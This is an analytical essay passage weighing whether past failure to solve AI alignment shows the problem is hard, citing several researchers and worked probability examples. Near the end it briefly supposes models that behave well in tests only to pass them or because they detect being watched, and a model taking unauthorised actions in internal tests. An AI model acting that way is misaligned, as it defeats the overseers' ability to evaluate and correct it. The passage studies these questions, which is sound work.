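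Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that society had put very little total effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail to make much progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts correction was therefore little evidence that no such formula exists. Christiano thought we mostly didn't know how hard the problem was, and that it might well be very hard.

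Cotton-Barratt's difficulty threshold can be used to estimate roughly how little past failure to solve alignment raises the chance that it is hard. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) considers whether alignment is about as big a problem as the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money. That would pay for 400,000 researcher-years at $500,000 each. Suppose alignment is solvable, and that the effort it needs could be anything from 10 to a million researcher-years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The chance that it needs more than 100,000, which is roughly Apollo's scale, is then 20%. After 1,000 researcher-years of failure, this chance rises to 33%, or to 25% if only a tenth of that work was aimed at the real problem.

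Many people in the field think most of the work misses the real problem. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares complains that hardly anyone is working on the hard parts, though he believes humanity can solve technical problems of this difficulty when it tries. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, writes in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* that the most common mistake is looking for clever ways to avoid the hard parts, usually by planning to hand them to some future AI. He grants that simple ideas are worth checking when a problem is new, but thinks alignment is past that stage.

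These complaints may be fair, but they weaken the argument from failure. If hardly anyone has worked on the hard parts, then the lack of a solution is only slight evidence about how hard they are. Soares and Wentworth therefore have to rely on their analysis of the problem, as they mostly do.

The attempts have been fairly varied. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) reviewed eight ideas that someone might offer as the key insight, including training an AI to imitate humans, breaking tasks into pieces that people can check, making the AI uncertain about what people want, and building systems that don't plan far ahead. Ngo thought each pointed to interesting research but that none would solve the hard version of the problem, in which the solution has to keep working however capable the AI becomes.

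He judged them by the rule of thumb that people who make an important breakthrough can usually explain its main insight so that listeners see why it would be a big one if true. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration easily meets this standard. Ngo offered Turing's imaginary computing machines as a possible counterexample, since a reader could have understood the whole construction and still wondered whether it was interesting.

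The forum writer adamShimi objected that great insights look compelling partly because we know how they turned out. The people who had them usually started from confused ideas they later threw away, and Ngo's rule would have ruled out many of those ideas. Ngo accepted much of this but said he mainly wanted researchers to distinguish a possible solution from their best lead. His rule is better for assessing a claimed breakthrough than for deciding which research to abandon.

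Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI safety, objected that alignment is an engineering problem, and that engineers often succeed without any single insight. Spaceflight was hard, but people achieved it by improving and combining many components. If Drexler is right, the lack of a short solution is little evidence about whether alignment is possible, because nobody should have expected one. Alignment could still be hard, just as Apollo cost $200 billion even though it needed no single insight.

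Varied attempts can still share a mistake. In *How are the following for "new, intuitively compelling insights"?*, Quintin Pope describes problems on which a few wrong background assumptions can block nearly all progress. He argues that the effort spent on such a problem before people notice the mistake is almost no evidence of how much work remains afterwards. He suspects that alignment is such a problem, because researchers assume that humans acquire their values by an unusually complicated process. If humans acquire them by a fairly simple learning process, as shard theory proposes, a similar process might give an AI values that people can live with.

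Pope's general point is sound, since even a large number of failures is limited evidence if they all share an assumption. His own proposal is less convincing. A critic pointed out that once an AI had more options, what it had learned to want could diverge from what people hoped it would want, much as people with an evolved taste for sugar invented sweeteners with almost no calories.

Even a correct idea might not settle the matter, because there is no agreed test for success. A proof of the sensitivity conjecture convinces anyone who checks it, but an alignment method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones, and a model may behave well during a test only in order to pass it. Ngo thinks this makes the search especially treacherous. He expects people to find more proposals with hidden flaws than proposals that work, because the pressure that makes a system more capable also tends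 to make it misaligned.

Somebody may have proposed a simple alignment method that works but failed to convince anyone else, as may also have happened with short statements of human values. The lack of an accepted solution is therefore only weak evidence that no simple one exists.

Arguments from the lack of a proof that alignment is impossible have the same weakness. One reader of Ngo's post asked for mathematical work showing that an aligned AI is impossible or unlikely, but didn't know where to find any. The reader's reason for asking was that people who fail to prove that something exists sometimes succeed in proving that it doesn't. If few people have tried to prove that alignment is impossible, the lack of a proof is little reason for optimism.

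A proof or a short algorithm wouldn't finish the work, either. Another commenter, with a background in safety-critical systems, said that even if someone delivered a verified design for an aligned AI, the proof might contain a bug, the software might not match the design, the hardware might fail, or people might misuse the system.

### Recent claims and how to weigh new evidence

The most detailed recent claims that alignment is hard come from people who think today's models behave fairly well but still expect trouble. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that alignment could easily be as hard as the Apollo programme and that there has been little evidence against this. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close. He reviews the original reasons for expecting difficulty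 and how far researchers have dealt with each one. This is a better argument than pointing to the lack of a solution, but the fact that we haven't ruled out such difficulty supports giving it a high probability only if there were already good reasons to do so.

AI systems may also make the search faster. Suppose a company gave automated researchers ten known failures in a model, and they mitigated all ten. If they could mitigate only three-quarters of such failures, they would mitigate all ten about 6% of the time. So the result would be good evidence that they could mitigate most such failures, and some evidence against Wentworth's suspicion of handing work to AI. But mitigating a failure only makes it less frequent or less serious, which may not be enough in a very powerful system. Success with known failures would also be little evidence about failures nobody had noticed.

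Suppose instead that a company shelved a new model because, in internal tests, it kept doing things its makers hadn't authorised. That would show that the company couldn't reliably align this model on its own schedule, but not that every simple method would have failed or how much more effort the company would have needed.

A failed test can be stronger evidence about a model than a passed one. Suppose a well-aligned model would pass a given test 95% of the time and a badly aligned one would pass 70% of the time, in some cases because it can tell that it is being watched. A well-aligned model is then about 1.4 times as likely to pass as a badly aligned one, while a badly aligned model is 6 times as likely to fail as a well-aligned one. To learn how hard alignment is in general, rather than whether one model is aligned, researchers would also need to know how many other methods people had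 tried on models of similar ability and how often those had worked.
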